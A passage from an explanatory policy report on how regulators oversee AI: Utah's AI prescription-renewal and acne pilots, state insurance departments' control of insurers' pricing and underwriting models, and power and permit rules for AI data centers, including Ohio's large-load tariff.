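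Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz responded that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help the patients it turned away but could also increase wrongful approvals. The office says its agreements give companies no incentive to refer fewer cases to physicians. But a company that charges $4 for a renewal and must pay physicians for their time surely saves money when it refers fewer of them.

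Seven months in, the pilot was still in phase one, so a physician was checking every renewal. The signed agreement calls for full review immediately after phase one, but Fierce Healthcare and Dinsmore both describe a 10 percent sample, so the state may have changed that term too. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the office extended it.

### The medical board's objection

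On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Their letter even dates the agreement to January 6, 2026, more than two months after the parties signed it.

On medical grounds, the members argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because the prescriber has to consider whether the drug still works, whether the dose is still right and whether a new illness or another drug makes it dangerous. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment can stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The letter also suggested that financial motives had overridden patient safety.

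The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the state's AI office replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal in phase one, so the pilot was already "operating safely at the standard of care." They said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They denied any financial interest and reminded the board that its role is advisory. In a footnote, they added that the board should have decided on such a letter in a public meeting.

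Full physician review is a good reason not to suspend the pilot immediately, but it does little to address the board's main objection. The board was worried about software taking over a clinical judgment, which happens in phases two and three. The pilot is meant to test whether that is safe, and its safety while a physician checks everything is weak evidence on that question.

The eleven signers were eight physicians and three physician assistants, whose professions could lose work to the software. That is a reason to check their arguments, and boards run by practitioners can face antitrust claims when they shut out competitors. But the signers asked for further discussion rather than a permanent ban, and anyone can check the risks they raised.

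They also got some of what they wanted. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that his office and the board had since formed a joint working group, and that new medical proposals now go to the group before approval. The state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, from Doctronic's list. It also introduced the separate count for each group of medications. San Francisco's objections to Waymo led to no added conditions in the company's 2023 permit. Utah's office could respond more easily because it can renegotiate an agreement at any time, although consulting the board before launch would have been better.

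### Should the AI see the patient's records?

Critics also objected that Doctronic's AI usually works without the patient's medical records. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy filled a prescription in March, but may not show that a blood test in April found failing kidneys. On May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) set out three options:

- Option A would let the AI renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the patient's records from another provider, or if the patient accepted a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician.
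- Option B would make Doctronic recommend the same two things, and record the patient's reasons for declining, but would let the renewal go ahead.
- Option C would leave the agreement as it was.

The office chose Option B. It reasoned that Option A would exclude many of the people the pilot could help most, since by one estimate about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also argued that ordinary care is less thorough than critics assume. Covering physicians often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval.

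Comparing Doctronic with a busy clinic is fair, because patients will choose between Doctronic and the care available to them. The comparison with a pharmacist's emergency refill is weaker, because that refill is a stopgap, usually for 30 days, while Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days at a time, more than once. The memorandum acknowledges that a patient's history matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic's service is for.

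The office relied heavily on the claim that Doctronic's list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Yet the same memorandum proposes requiring current laboratory results for patients on blood thinners and a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. It also names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug that is on the list. Option A might do more for safety than the office acknowledged, at least for these drugs. A requirement limited to those drugs would have kept most of the benefit of easy access.

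For blood thinners, the memorandum also proposed asking patients about bleeding before each refill, limiting the first supply to 30 days, and having patients see a physician after about 90 days. The office's FAQ lists the new phase-two test and the removal of the two drugs as changes to the contract, but doesn't mention these safeguards or the recommendation about records.

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. A company that promises a regulator that patients will keep their legal remedies shouldn't be able to limit those remedies in its terms of service.

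### What 1,250 reviewed cases can show

Utah signed an agreement with Legion Health in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Unlike the Doctronic agreement, it includes numerical tests. Legion's AI renews only maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. It can't renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must refer the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

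According to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and the AI must agree with the physician more than 98 percent of the time. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after the prescription goes out, and the required agreement rises to more than 99 percent.

Legion must reach more than 98 percent agreement in its first 250 cases, which allows at most four disagreements. In the next 1,000 cases it can have at most nine. Doctronic's rates of 91 and 97 percent would both fail the first test. This doesn't prove that Doctronic's system is worse, because the two companies handle different drugs and may count disagreements differently. But it suggests that the state should have written a numerical threshold into the first agreement.

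Chance can considerably affect the results of a 250-case test. An AI that physicians would disagree with in 3 percent of cases over the long run, which is worse than the limit, would still pass with four or fewer disagreements about one time in eight. An AI with an acceptable long-run rate of 1.5 percent would fail about a third of the time. The larger second test would almost certainly catch the 3 percent system, but by then patients would be receiving its prescriptions before anyone had checked them.

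Rare harms are harder to find. The rule of thumb for crash-free miles, about 3 in *n*, also works for renewals:

| Cases with no serious harm | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 250 | About 1 in 83 |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 333 |
| 1,250 | About 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

If one renewal in 1,000 led to a serious injury, the first 250 cases would have a 78 percent chance of including no such injuries, and all 1,250 would have a 29 percent chance. At that rate, a service that handled 100,000 renewals a year would seriously injure about 100 people a year. The injury could be a suicide attempt by a patient on an antidepressant whose worsening mood the chatbot missed, or a brain bleed in a patient on a blood thinner.

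These figures also hold only if reviewers would notice every injury. Physicians in the pilots mostly judge the AI's decision around the time it is made, using information the AI collected. If the AI doesn't ask about a new medicine, the physician may not know about it either, and both will approve the renewal. Agreement rates can't reveal mistakes they share. To find such mistakes, the state would need to follow patients for months, perhaps through hospital and pharmacy records, and compare them with similar patients who got refills in the usual way.

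The state should treat the 1,250 cases as a check for frequent mistakes, and keep looking for rare ones after a company passes. It would be unreasonable to expect a pilot to rule out every rare harm before it expands, since no clinic has to do this for its own refill process.

### The acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah went beyond renewals and let an AI choose a patient's first prescription. Nolla Health's system assesses acne in adults and selects a cream or gel. News reports gave conflicting accounts of the physician's role. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes physician oversight with three stages of review, while the headline *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) suggests there was none. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* makes the narrower claim that patients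 don't need an in-person visit.

Bruce and KSL describe the start of the pilot correctly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires Nolla to follow the attached safety protocol, and the office's FAQ describes the stages. In stage one, two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. In later stages, a prescription can go out before a physician has seen it, so Sunil's headline would fit those stages.

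| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Assess acne and prescribe creams or gels |
| Review before the pharmacy | One physician, first 250 renewals in each drug group | One physician, first 250 requests | Two physicians, every case in stage one |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed contract | Above 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
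| Next stage | Review of 1,000 patients' renewals afterward | Review of 1,000 requests afterward, above 99% agreement | Weekly review afterward |
| Long-term review | 5–10% a month | Random sample each month | At least 10% a month |

Nolla's required agreement rate is lower than Legion's, even though diagnosing a patient is harder than renewing a prescription. The lower rate is defensible because physicians often differ over which acne cream to try first, and the wrong choice usually does little damage. Nolla's AI can't prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. It must also turn away or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

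The office calls these exclusions hard stops, and Nolla can't leave stage one if the system misses any across "hundreds of cases." But a case tests a hard stop only if the patient has the condition that should trigger it. Suppose 300 people use the service and ten are pregnant. If the AI correctly stops all ten, that result is still consistent with a system that misses about a quarter of pregnant patients. The company could estimate the miss rate better by testing the system with a few thousand simulated pregnant patients who mention the pregnancy in different ways or don't mention it at first.

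Some of Nolla's terms seem to reflect lessons from Doctronic. The 12 months begin when the service opens, not when the parties sign. Nolla can't disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service, and must show those terms to the office before launch. It must report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, which immediately returns every prescription to physician review. This automatic response is probably the best safeguard in any of the agreements, because nobody has to decide under pressure whether to stop a popular service. But like Doctronic's reporting duty, it works only if someone tells the company about the injury.

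### Licensing the AI itself

The office says its agreements do not license AI companies to practice medicine. The Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank, would go further, with a model law under which states would license AI systems as providers. The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes giving software that status. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasize that AI should assist physicians rather than replace them. Its response to the Doctronic pilot was milder. The Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions* described the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, as cautiously optimistic.

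Licensing an AI system is attractive because it would put responsibility on the company that controls the software. A medical board could then ask for test results, limit the system to certain conditions and suspend it after a failure. Under the ordinary rules, the board can only discipline the physicians who used the system, one at a time, even if the same fault misled all of them.

A physician's license relies on years of supervised training, exams that are a proxy for much wider knowledge, and a person who could lose their career. An AI can pass the same exams and still fail in ways that no physician would. A physician's license also covers nearly all of medicine, because boards trust physicians to recognize what they can't handle. A license for an AI would have to name the conditions, patients and drugs it covers, and probably the software version, which would make it more like a California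 driverless permit than a medical license. Such a license wouldn't remove the federal barriers to AI prescribing.

Physicians have a financial interest in the AMA's position because it preserves a paid role for them. Patients also benefit, but only if the physician actually reviews the case. Utah's pilots show how easily that role can become a formality. In Doctronic's third phase, most renewals would carry the name of a physician who hadn't reviewed them, and the state had agreed not to discipline the physician for that. States should require real review if they want a physician to be responsible, or hold the company directly responsible if they think the software no longer needs that review.

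Utah can put off that choice only temporarily. Even with both extensions, Doctronic's agreement would expire in October 2028. The ordinary ban on unlicensed practice would then apply again unless the legislature had replaced it.

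## How do insurance regulators control insurers' use of AI?

Insurance regulators can control AI more directly than medical boards can, because the company that uses the AI also holds the license. Insurers use predictive models to set prices, to decide whom to cover (underwriting), and to sort, investigate and pay claims. Each American state's insurance department regulates this work. The departments coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model rules but can't make a state adopt them.

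### The certificate of authority

An insurer needs a certificate of authority from every state where it sells policies. Because the certificate covers the whole company, the insurer is responsible even for models built by vendors, which often hold no insurance license.

*Official Order of the Texas Commissioner of Insurance* (2025), from the Texas Department of Insurance, shows how a regulator can hold an insurer responsible for overseeing an ordinary contractor. First Chicago, a car insurer, had hired an outside agency to appoint agents, collect premiums and file rates. Texas cited the insurer because its contract with the agency lacked required terms and because it had skipped a required annual audit of the agency. A department could regulate insurers' use of software vendors in much the same way if its rules required similar contracts and audits.

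Insurance departments rarely need to revoke an insurer's license. Revocation would force policyholders to find new coverage, and it would be far too severe a response to one bad pricing variable. First Chicago, for example, paid a $150,000 penalty and kept its license.

### Review of rates and policy forms

Insurers generally have to file their prices with the state, along with the rules that produce them. The usual legal standard is that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. "Unfairly discriminatory" mostly means charging different prices to people who present the same risk, so a rate can pass even if one racial group pays more on average.

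States differ on whether insurers need approval before they change their rates. California insurers must justify a change and wait for the commissioner's approval, and Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, says the same applies to their underwriting rules. Texas lets insurers use new rates as soon as they file them, according to the InsuranceNewsNet column *As Texas new insurance commissioner takes office*. A department that approves rates in advance can refuse a price the insurer can't explain, including one from a vendor's secret formula. Without advance approval, the department has to find the problem when the price is already in use and then order a change.

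Departments also review policy forms, the wording of the insurance contract. This review matters less for AI, though a department could object to a clause that let an insurer settle claims by software without giving claimants a way to reach a person. Neither kind of review normally covers the model an insurer uses to flag a claim as suspicious.

### Maryland's rejection of Allstate's algorithm

The best documented case of a regulator stopping an insurer's algorithm began in 2013, when Allstate told Maryland's insurance regulator that its new risk model showed nearly all of its 93,000 car insurance customers in the state were paying outdated premiums. The company didn't want to move everyone to the new prices at once, so it asked to adjust each policy with an algorithm that included a "retention model," which predicts whether a customer will stay after a price change.

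The Maryland regulator's staff asked for more information, and Allstate eventually supplied the proposed price for every customer. The Markup (2020), a news organization, later analyzed those figures with Consumer Reports. Two 42-year-old women in Baltimore County were paying premiums that would each have had to rise by about $1,166 to match their risk. Under the proposal, the one paying $3,611 for six months would have paid $706 more, and the one paying $1,885 would have paid $86 more. The algorithm also capped discounts at half a percent, so a man who was overpaying by $3,772 would have saved $26.

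Maryland's insurance regulator disapproved the filing in May 2014, writing that Allstate had not limited increases in a way that "treats all insureds with like insuring or risk characteristics equally." It did not need a law on algorithms to do this. Because it reviewed the plan in advance, it stopped the algorithm before any customer paid the new price. But the rejection didn't lower prices for customers who were already overcharged, since the old rates presumably stayed in force until Allstate filed new ones.

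Allstate says it withdrew the filing, and that the reporting was misleading because the plan never took effect. Maryland says Allstate withdrew it after the denial letter.

Other states responded differently to similar plans. Florida and Georgia objected. Allstate's filings in at least ten states mentioned a retention model. A spokesman for Arkansas said the only customer groupings its law bars are those based partly on race, color, creed or national origin. New Mexico had approved a filing without review, as it normally did, and its officials did not know whether the filing contained a retention model.

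### Market conduct examinations

In a market conduct examination, the insurance department reviews a company's files to see how it has treated customers. This is the main way to check claims models, which rate review doesn't cover, and it can also show whether the insurer charges the prices it filed.

Texas examined First Chicago by drawing random samples of policies, claims and complaints, and found violations, none of which involved AI. In one policy out of 100, the company had applied the wrong rating factor, giving a good-driver discount to someone who didn't qualify. In 16 of 25 payments for totaled cars, it lacked reasonable standards for prompt investigation. The examination covered January 2022 to September 2023, and the penalty came in April 2025, so this kind of protection can take a long time to reach customers.

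Samples of this size are better for finding scattered human mistakes than faults in a model. A random sample of 100 policies has about a 60 percent chance of missing a pricing fault that affects one customer in 200. Examiners who compare each policy with the filed rules would also pass a model that applied an unfair formula correctly. To detect the unfairness, they need data on all the customers together, which an insurer that prices by computer should be able to provide.

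Complaints can prompt an examination. California examined State Farm after customers complained about its handling of claims from the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. Insurance Journal's *California Taking Action Against State Farm Over LA Wildfire Claims* (2026) reported that examiners identified 398 violations. But customers complain about problems they can see, such as a late check, and a driver can't see that an algorithm withheld a discount.

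### What the NAIC's model bulletin asks for

On December 4, 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The near-final text (NAIC, 2023) is addressed to all insurers that hold certificates of authority and reminds them that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with existing insurance law.

Under the bulletin, each insurer should keep a written program for governing its use of AI, in proportion to the harm its systems could do. Senior managers should be responsible for the program, which should cover each system from design to retirement. Insurers should check vendors before buying from them and, where appropriate, write contracts that allow audits and require vendors to cooperate with regulators. They should also keep records of how they validated each model, what data it uses and how they watch for declining performance. The bulletin encourages testing for errors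 and unfair discrimination but doesn't specify a method or a passing score.

About half the states have adopted the NAIC's model bulletin. Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* put the number at 24 in 2025, while Mills (2026), in *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*, counted 23 states and Washington, D.C. The counts may match if the first included D.C. as a state. Texas issued its own version in June 2026, the Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner’s Bulletin # B-0003-26* (2026), and its opening closely follows the NAIC's wording.

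### How a bulletin can apply existing law

An insurance department can issue a bulletin without waiting for new legislation because existing law already bans the conduct. The NAIC's bulletin relies on older laws against unfair trade practices, unfair claims settlement and unfair rates, which apply whether an insurer uses a neural network or a printed table. As PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Model Bulletin* (2024) explains, rating laws apply whatever method an insurer uses to develop its prices.

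Departments had already used bulletins this way against "price optimization," or varying premiums by what customers will tolerate. In 2015, California's department told insurers that the practice was illegal and gave those using it until August to file new rating plans, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Case Update*. By 2020, at least 18 states and Washington, D.C., had issued statements against it. In September 2026, Texas reminded its insurers that it prohibits discriminatory rates. WTAW's *Texas Department of Insurance Reminds Insurers That Texas Prohibits Discriminatory Rates* links the reminder to the governor's campaign for cheaper property insurance.

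A bulletin can't create a new offense. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) states that bulletins "establish neither binding norms nor finally determine issues or rights." A department would therefore have trouble penalizing an insurer merely for lacking a written AI program if all its decisions were lawful.

In practice, regulators put pressure on insurers through examinations. When Connecticut adopted the model bulletin in 2024, the Connecticut Insurance Department (2024) told insurers which documents it might request during an examination. An insurer that can't produce records of testing will struggle to persuade an examiner that its model is fair. There seem to be no published cases since 2023 of a department penalizing an insurer over its AI program.

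Connecticut has proposed going further, with ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and mechanisms to halt AI actions that the insurer hasn't authorized (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, December 4, 2026).

### What the evaluation tool has found

The NAIC has also written a standard set of questions, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, for examiners who may know little about machine learning. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* describes four parts, in which an insurer reports how much it uses AI, explains how it governs that use, details its high-risk systems, and describes the data behind its models.

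Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Connecticut and Florida, began trying it in March 2026. According to the NAIC (2026), they used it in market conduct examinations, financial reviews and general inquiries. By April they had mostly questioned insurers based in their own states, as Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026) noted, so the answers may not represent the whole industry.

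Insurers' trade groups objected before the pilot started. In a joint letter of December 2025, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, they complained that regulators could choose whether to take part but companies could not, and that companies could apparently face penalties for what they disclosed. The complaint about penalties has some merit, because a company that expects a fine for a candid answer will have its lawyers write the answer, and regulators will learn less about whether the questions work.

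The pilot's findings are still mostly unknown. Florida told an August meeting that the pilot had been "really effective," with the states conferring almost weekly, according to Monitaur's *NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot*, a blog post by a company that sells AI governance software. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC widened the pilot to machine learning in September. No public account seems to give the number of faulty models regulators found or name an insurer that changed one. There is evidence that regulators find the tool useful for asking questions, but not yet that it catches unfair models.

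### Colorado's statute and rules

A 2021 Colorado law directly addresses the gap in traditional rating law. It bars insurers from unfairly discriminating by race, sex, disability and several other traits. It also directs the insurance commissioner to write rules against using external data, algorithms and predictive models in ways that have this effect. External data means information not in the usual application, such as credit history, shopping habits, education or home ownership.

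A model can violate the Colorado law without using race as an input. Under the statute's definition, a violation requires that the model correlate with a protected trait and produce a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait, beyond what the insurer's losses and costs can reasonably explain.

The Colorado insurance commissioner's first rules covered governance at life insurers. The state extended them to car insurers and health plans in August 2025, and those companies must have evidence of compliance ready from July 2026, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). Health plans must keep a human involved in coverage decisions, including advance approval of treatments, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). Much of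 this resembles the NAIC's bulletin, but Colorado wrote it as a regulation under a specific statute, so an insurer can break the rule simply by not having the required program.

### Colorado's proposed test for life insurers

The Colorado Division of Insurance also drafted a numerical test for life insurers in 2023. The draft, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, would have applied to any life insurer that used external data, or models built on it, in underwriting.

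#### Estimating race from a name and address

Life insurers generally don't record applicants' race, so the draft would have made them estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). The method starts with how people with a given surname describe their race in census data. It then adjusts that estimate for the first name and the place where the person lives:

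P(race | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to," and the method rescales the results so the probabilities for all groups add up to 100 percent. The formula assumes that, within each racial group, people's names are unrelated to where they live.

In a simplified case with only two groups, Black and white, suppose equal numbers of Black and white people share an applicant's surname, so the odds that she is Black start at 1 to 1. Her first name is twice as common among Black people, which raises the odds to 2 to 1. But her neighborhood contains 0.1 percent of the state's Black residents and 0.3 percent of its white residents, which divides the odds by three. The final odds are 2 to 3, or a 40 percent chance that she is Black.

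The draft would have sorted applicants into four groups (Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and white) but didn't specify how an insurer should decide whether a 40 percent probability puts an applicant in a group. If the insurer chose the most likely group, it would count her as white.

#### A worked example

The insurer would then compare each group's approval rate with the rate for white applicants. It could adjust for policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use. It would have to investigate further if the difference was at least five percentage points and statistically significant, with a p-value below .05. A p-value below .05 means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time if the groups' true rates were equal.

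Here are three invented insurers whose Black and white applicants are alike in age, coverage and the other adjustment factors:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Black applicants approved | 1,660 of 2,000 (83%) | 1,730 of 2,000 (86.5%) | 33 of 40 (82.5%) |
| Gap | 7 points | 3.5 points | 7.5 points |
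| Statistically significant? | Yes | Yes | No (p is about 0.2) |
| Result | Must test individual variables | No further testing | No further testing |

Insurer C has the widest gap but would pass because it has so few applicants. It might fail later, since each annual test would add another year of applications. Insurer B's gap is almost certainly real, but the draft would have allowed it. A separate test would have compared premiums, and a statistically significant difference of 5 percent or more would have led to further testing.

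Insurer A would next run two regressions to estimate how much each variable affects approval. The first would include all of its underwriting variables, and the second would add estimated race. If adding estimated race changed the weight on credit history, for example, credit history might have been partly standing in for race. Under the draft, any such change would make the variable and the model using it unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer would have to fix the problem immediately.

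This last step was badly designed. It set no minimum for the change, and adding a variable to a regression nearly always moves the other weights a little. In the type of regression the draft required for approvals, those weights can move even when the variables are unrelated to race. The test also used no data on deaths or claims, although the statute's standard is whether a gap exceeds what losses and costs can explain. An insurer could therefore have failed because of a variable that accurately predicts who will die sooner. Yet the test would not have counted any part of the gap that came from traditional factors such as medical history.

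#### The cost of guessing race

Mistakes in the race estimates can also hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose 70 percent of the applicants an insurer labels Black are Black, 10 percent of those it labels white are Black, and everyone else is white. If the mistakes are unrelated to approval, the measured gap will be 60 percent of the real one (70 minus 10). A real gap of 8 points would then appear as 4.8 points and fall below the threshold.

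The error could also make the measured gap too large. Because the method uses addresses, it may be more likely to label Black applicants as white if they live in mostly white, wealthier neighborhoods. If those applicants are approved more often than other Black applicants, removing them from the Black group lowers that group's measured approval rate.

The estimates are still useful despite these problems, because an insurer that collected no information on race and made no estimates could not measure a racial gap at all. Asking applicants their race would be more accurate, but many might refuse or suspect that the answer would affect their price. The estimates work best as a reason to investigate further, and they are not reliable enough to support a hard threshold at exactly five points.

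#### Was the test adopted?

Colorado had not adopted the test by June 2026, five years after the statute passed. The draft rule called for the first reports on April 1, 2024. In October 2024, the state told life insurers to leave testing out of their annual reports because it had no final rule. A year later, it extended the waiver to the reports due in December 2025 but still expected testing results in later reports. In June 2026, it reissued the waiver bulletin and dropped that expectation. The waiver now covers life, car and health insurers until the state adopts testing rules for each, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

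The state hasn't explained the delay in these bulletins. The American Academy of Actuaries supported Colorado's overall aim, but its first recommendation on the design concerned the race estimates. The life insurers' trade group wrote a competing draft, which the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) commented on that July. Choosing the number at which an insurer fails a test for unfair discrimination is much harder than agreeing that insurers should test for it.

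### New York's circular letter

New York's Department of Financial Services issued a circular letter in July 2024 on the use of AI and external data in underwriting and pricing. Like the NAIC's bulletin, the letter interprets existing law, but it is more specific about testing.

Under the letter, an insurer should first check whether its model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer should look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Even if it finds one, the insurer should search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would still meet its business needs. The letter lists several statistics that insurers may use, including ratios of approval rates, but sets no threshold.

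This sequence deals with the main flaw in Colorado's draft because it lets an insurer defend a variable by showing that it predicts losses, but it also gives the insurer a lot of room to judge its own explanation. The letter is firmer on vendors. An insurer remains responsible for tools it buys and can't rely solely on a vendor's assurance that they don't discriminate.

### How much can regulators learn from company records?

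An insurance department can demand records without proving that anyone was harmed, whereas a customer who suspects an unfair price would usually have to sue to see anything similar. Departments can also see trade secrets, because the law lets them keep much of what they receive confidential. This confidentiality makes insurers more willing to share details of their models, but it prevents outsiders from checking the department's work. After Georgia rejected an Allstate plan as discriminatory, it told reporters it was legally barred from explaining why in more detail, and Maryland initially told them that its denial letter didn't exist.

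The larger weakness is that regulators get most of their records from the insurers themselves. Rich Piazza, the chief actuary at Louisiana's insurance department, told The Markup that insurers answer truthfully but volunteer little, so a regulator who doesn't know what to ask may never learn what is in a model. In February 2015, Allstate told his department that no state had disapproved its new pricing method, although Maryland had done so nine months earlier. Allstate described the Maryland plan as "withdrawn." California's DMV treated a misleading account from Cruise as grounds for suspension, but it is unclear whether any insurance department penalized Allstate for its misleading account.

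Written AI programs could make the problem worse if examiners treat complete paperwork as proof that a model is fair. Colorado also lets insurers attest that they use no external data instead of filing the usual report, so the state relies on those insurers to classify their own data correctly.

The Maryland case suggests that individual customers' premiums are a better record to request. In a companion analysis of the filing, The Markup (2020) worked without Allstate's formula, using each customer's old premium, the premium that matched the customer's risk, and the premium Allstate proposed to charge. From these and a few personal details, a three-level decision tree could predict more than 99 percent of the time whether a customer would get a decrease, a small increase or a large one. A department could ask for the same figures whenever an insurer changes a pricing model, and could run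 made-up applicants through an underwriting or claims model to compare the results. The vendor could keep its formula secret, and the examiner wouldn't have to rely on the company's description of the model.

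## What do power, air and building permits for data centers control?

The officials who approve a data center rule on a building, its power supply and its emissions. An insurance examiner can ask what a company's model charges each customer, but a zoning board has no similar reason to look at the work the computers do. A large AI data center usually needs most of these permissions, though the details vary by state:

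| Permission | Who usually grants it | What its terms can control |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county | Use of the land, distance from homes, noise |
| Building permit | City or county | Structure, wiring, fire safety |
| Air permit | State environmental agency or local air board, under federal law | Pollution from turbines and backup generators |
| Water supply and discharge | Local water utility and state agency | How much water the site draws and what it releases |
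| Grid connection | Utility, on terms that a state commission approves | Cost, timing, size of demand, cuts in an emergency |
| On-site generation | Air agency, and in some cases the state utility commission | Emissions, and when the plant must serve the grid |

A developer that can't get a power, air or building permit may have to redesign the project or look for another site. A city can also use zoning to block a project by refusing to rezone the land, or it can adopt a moratorium, which stops new applications while officials rewrite the rules. If the city approves the project, it can ask for a wall to block noise or limit the hours when the owner tests backup generators.

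### Ohio's large-load tariff

Utilities can impose a moratorium too. AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped accepting new data centers in 2023, citing limits on the grid. According to *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026), 50 customers wanted a total of 30 gigawatts by summer 2025, roughly three times New York City's peak demand. Some developers ask for power at several sites but build at only one. If a utility builds lines to every site, its other customers can end up paying for the unused ones.

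AEP Ohio replaced the moratorium with a large-load tariff, a set of terms for customers with very high power demand. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved it in July 2025. The terms came from a settlement among the utility, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others (PUCO, 2025). Technology companies had pushed unsuccessfully for shorter contracts and a more flexible ramp-up.

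AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* covers new data centers and expansions of 25 megawatts or more. The utility counts affiliated companies' new sites together when it sets the minimum charge, so a developer can't lower that charge by splitting a large project into small ones. Data centers that already had service or a contract are exempt for now. Other data center customers must control a specific site, pay $10,000 to $100,000 for a study, and then sign a contract for a fixed amount of power, called the contract capacity. The contract lasts for a ramp-up period of up to four years, plus eight more years.

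The most important term is the minimum demand charge. Utilities bill large customers partly for their peak demand in the month, because the wires have to be big enough for the peak. Under the tariff, a data center pays for a minimum demand even if it draws less. For a contract capacity of *C* megawatts, the minimum is:

- 15 + 0.85 × (*C* − 25), if *C* is between 25 and 75
- 57.5 + (*C* − 75), if *C* is above 75, but never more than 0.85 × *C*

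| Contract capacity | Calculation | Minimum demand | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 15 + 0.85 × 25 | 36.25 MW | 72.5% |
| 100 MW | 57.5 + 25 | 82.5 MW | 82.5% |
| 200 MW | 57.5 + 125 = 182.5, above the cap | 170 MW | 85% |

Under AEP Ohio's tariff, a data center with a 100-megawatt contract that draws only 40 megawatts in a month pays for 82.5 megawatts. Recent use can raise the minimum a little, because the customer must pay for at least 85 percent of its highest monthly demand in the past 11 months. If the site reached its full 100 megawatts in January, it pays for at least 85 megawatts through December. Under the previous tariff the minimum was 65 percent, according to the law firm Vorys.

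At a hypothetical demand charge of $10 per kilowatt per month, the minimum for the 100-megawatt site would be $825,000 a month. Unless the customer has both a strong credit rating and a lot of cash, it must also post collateral worth half of its minimum charges for the whole contract. Those charges total $79.2 million for the eight years after the ramp-up, so the collateral would be at least $39.6 million.

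Leaving early saves the customer almost nothing. It can't end the contract until five years after the ramp-up, and must then pay an exit fee equal to 36 months of minimum charges, or $29.7 million in this example. Only three years of the contract remain at that point, so the fee equals the minimum the customer would have owed by staying. The customer can instead ask AEP Ohio to assign up to a quarter of its capacity to another data center, but it can't profit from the transfer, which discourages developers from reserving power just to resell it.

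### What happened to the requests for power

Under the new process, the original 30 gigawatts of interest shrank to formal study requests for 13 gigawatts at 36 sites, and by February 2026 developers had signed contracts for 5.6 gigawatts, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. In The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), AEP Ohio said that requiring a financial commitment had filtered out speculative projects "as the tariff was designed to do."

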